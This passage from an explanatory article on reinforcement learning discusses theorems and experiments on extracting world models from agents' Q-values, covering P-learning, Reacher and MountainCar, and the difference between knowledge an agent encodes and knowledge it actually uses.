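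Nayebi also replaces the limit on the worst failure rate with a limit on the average, which is closer to how researchers measure real agents. But with this change, deeper goals no longer make up for failures. In a fully observed world, an average failure rate of 0.1 allows an average error of at least 0.1 in the recovered probabilities, however deep the goals are.

Even perfect transition probabilities don't always determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose it takes the left chute and lands in cell 5. Whether the right chute would have dropped it into cell 1 on that occasion depends on whether the same chance event, such as a gust of wind, affects both chutes. Nayebi proves that no amount of success at these goals settles such questions in general.

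### Working backwards from values

Few agents can accept a goal like "land in cell 1 at most seven times out of ten". Letcher and colleagues start from more ordinary agents, which learn Q-values for several simple goals. These values obey a version of the Bellman equation from the first section:

Q(s, a, g) = expected value of [r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)]

Here g is the goal, s′ is the state that follows action a in state s, and V is the value of s′ under the agent's policy. Q-learning, a standard training method, takes the world as given and adjusts the values until the two sides of the equation agree. Letcher and colleagues' method, P-learning, instead keeps the values fixed and makes the sides agree by adjusting a model of the world, the probabilities of s′. It uses the agent's Q-values and policy and the reward formula, but no data from the environment.

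Each goal gives one equation for each action in each state. In the corridor, solving the equations means finding the row of the table that matches the agent's Q-values for entering the chute. The number of goals needed to solve the equations depends on the world.

| World | Goals that are enough |
|---|---|
| Finite, no chance | One, for almost any reward formula |
| Finite, each action leads to one of N known states | N − 1 varied goals |
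| Finite, each action leads to one of N unknown states | 2N − 1 varied goals |
| Finite, any action may lead anywhere | As many varied goals as states |
| Continuous, no chance, reward for coming close to a target | Targets everywhere in the space |

The goal in cell 3 is one of the rare exceptions in the first row, because it creates an exact tie. Giving the agent a reward of 0.01 for entering cell 1 would break the tie, since entering it would then be worth 0.82 instead of 0.81. But if the agent's Q-values could be wrong by 0.005, no method could reliably tell the two worlds apart.

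Chance makes the problem harder because different mixtures of outcomes can have the same average value. With a goal in cell 1, a chute has a value of 0.9 if it always leads to cell 2, but also if it leads to cell 1 about 47% of the time and to cell 3 otherwise. If the chute can lead to any of the five cells, there are only four unknown probabilities, because the five add up to 1, and four varied goals are enough to find them. For continuous worlds with chance, Letcher and colleagues have a proof only for agents that follow the same policy whatever the goal.

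#### An arm trained on four targets

P-learning often worked with far fewer goals than the theorems require. The main experiment used Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The agent earned reward for bringing its fingertip close to one of four targets, placed one unit from the centre in the four compass directions. The reward depended only on the fingertip's position, not its speed.

The agent's Q-values were not very accurate, with a normalised mean squared error of 0.57, but the model that P-learning extracted from them had an error of only 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. One possible explanation is that P-learning uses the agent's values on both sides of the equation. Values that are wrong overall can still be consistent with one another, and training on the Bellman equation produces that consistency.

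The small error alone is weak evidence that the extracted model captures how the arm moves. An arm doesn't move far in one step, and the network that P-learning trained was built to predict the change from the present state, so even a model that predicted no change might have had a small error. Letcher and colleagues also tested the extracted model by planning with it, and a model that predicted no change would have been useless for that.

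The researchers trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model, for three goals the agent had never had. The first was a fingertip position twice as far from the centre as any training target, the second was a particular pair of joint angles, and the third was a particular speed for each joint. All three policies were close to optimal in the real simulation. The target speed of 2 was outside the range of −1 to 1 from which they had drawn starting states for the extraction.

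The team repeated the experiment with 42 network sizes and ten training runs for each. Networks that earned more reward on the training targets had more accurate extracted models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. They also led to better policies for the unseen goals, with a correlation of 0.95. This is strong evidence that the quality of the model depended on training and not just on the extraction method. But it doesn't show that the agents earned more because their models were better. P-learning computes the model from the network's Q-values, and more accurate Q-values also lead to better actions, so a network that learned better values would improve on both measures.

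In simpler four-room grid worlds, one goal was enough for nearly perfect recovery when nothing was random. Four goals were enough when wind sometimes pushed the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported.

#### Two agents with nearly the same model

In MountainCar, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out. Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on four goals involving only the car's position and another on four involving only its velocity. The models extracted from the two agents were almost identical. They differed from each other by 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, about 42 times less than they differed from the true world (7.2 × 10⁻³).

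Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. But the two models contain nearly the same mistakes. If the agents had made their mistakes independently, the models should differ from each other about as much as they differ from the truth. The shared mistakes suggest a common cause, which could be either a similarity in what the agents learned or the extraction method, which was the same for both. Extracting a model from an untrained agent would help distinguish these explanations, because mistakes caused by the method should appear there too.

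The position-trained agent's model still had to be fairly accurate to pass its planning tests. In one, the car had to reach the top without exceeding a speed of 0.05, although the fastest way up involves speeds of at least 0.06.

### Does this amount to surplus knowledge?

The Reacher agent was rewarded only for positions, yet its values contained enough information to plan for speeds. Even for a position goal, speed matters indirectly. An arm swinging towards the target will arrive sooner than one in the same pose swinging away from it, so accurate Q-values have to depend on speed and on how each action changes it. In MountainCar, the agent can't reach the top without building up speed, and the slope at each position affects how its speed changes. Each agent therefore needed both position and speed, whichever one its goals mentioned.

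Letcher and colleagues propose, as an informal hypothesis, that agents trained on a few goals about some variables tend to encode an accurate model of all the variables that depend on one another. This hypothesis concerns relevant variables, and the equations rule out extraction for irrelevant ones. Suppose that going down the chute also switches on a lamp in the corridor, and that every goal is about reaching a cell. Landing in cell 1 then has the same value for every goal whether the lamp is on or off, so no number of these goals can reveal what the chute does to the lamp, though a single goal involving the lamp could.

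The theorems avoid this problem by assuming that every difference between states matters to the agent's reward or goals. "Almost any reward formula" means one that gives a slightly different reward in every state, including states that differ only in whether the lamp is on. The agents that Richens and colleagues describe must be able to pursue goals about any state, so they need to know about the lamp too. As Nayebi puts it, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. The theorems support the prediction that agents with more goals must learn more about their world, but they don't imply that any agent learns more than its goals require.

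The theorems also assume a competence that many successful agents lack. For example, we can conclude little about KataGo from a theorem that requires a low failure rate in every situation, because KataGo loses to opponents trained against it. Nor do the theorems imply that training will produce a competent agent. In Allchin's harder tasks it mostly didn't, and the theorems don't imply that an unsuccessful agent knows its world.

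Letcher and colleagues' successful agent knew more about its world than their proofs guarantee. Its four targets didn't cover the space in which its arm could move, so the theorem for continuous worlds didn't guarantee an accurate model. The network may have filled the gaps by generalising smoothly between the situations it had practised. The extra knowledge still concerns how the arm moves, which the agent needed to know to hit its targets.

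### Extractable and represented knowledge

The simplest kind of Q-learning agent stores one number for each combination of state, action and goal, and picks the action with the highest number. P-learning could recover the chute's destination from these numbers, but none of them stands for the destination and the agent never uses it. Similarly, anyone can draw a map from a table of the distances between enough towns, but the table contains no map, and a driver can use it to find the nearest town without one.

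The theorems about Q-values apply to this agent as much as to a neural network, since they don't depend on how an agent stores its values. A successful extraction therefore shows that the values contain enough information to reconstruct the world, but it can't show that the agent represents the world in a form it could use to predict what an action will do. Richens and colleagues say the same about their own theorem, which proves that the agent's policy encodes a model but not that the agent plans with it.

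They also see an advantage over probing, which can leave it unclear whether the knowledge is in the agent or the probe. Their method is the same for every agent and needs no labels. P-learning does train a network, but only on the agent's values and the reward formula, so the network can't have learned the world's rules from examples of transitions.

However, both methods depend heavily on the researcher. In P-learning, the researcher supplies the reward formula, the discount and a description of the possible states, and does all the computing. Richens and colleagues' method combines the agent's answers to many goals to estimate a single probability. The agent's weights must contain the information, but its activations during any one episode need not. A probe, by contrast, tests what the activations contain while the agent pursues a particular goal.

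The two methods can disagree in either direction. The agent with a table of numbers has extractable knowledge of the chute but no representation of it. An agent with a camera might represent the lamp in activations that a probe could read, even though its values don't depend on the lamp. Extraction is therefore unsuitable for detecting irrelevant knowledge, however accurate it is for relevant facts.

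The distinction also affects what the agent can do. The Reacher agent's goals were all fingertip positions, and it had not learned to pursue a target speed. The researchers extracted the model and did the planning. The strongest sense of knowing from the first section requires an agent to use its knowledge for a new purpose, but here the extra ability belonged to the agent and the researchers' planner together. The evidence from Sokoban is narrower but more direct, because researchers traced how the network itself uses part of a transition model to extend its plans.

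Moving the chute would be one way to test whether an agent consults a model. Suppose an agent has learned to reach all five cells, and the chute then leads to cell 5 instead of cell 1. An agent that predicts where the chute leads could correct that one prediction after a few trips and adjust its behaviour for every goal. An agent that stores only values would have to relearn the value of entering the chute separately for each goal. P-learning could have extracted the same model from both agents before the change.
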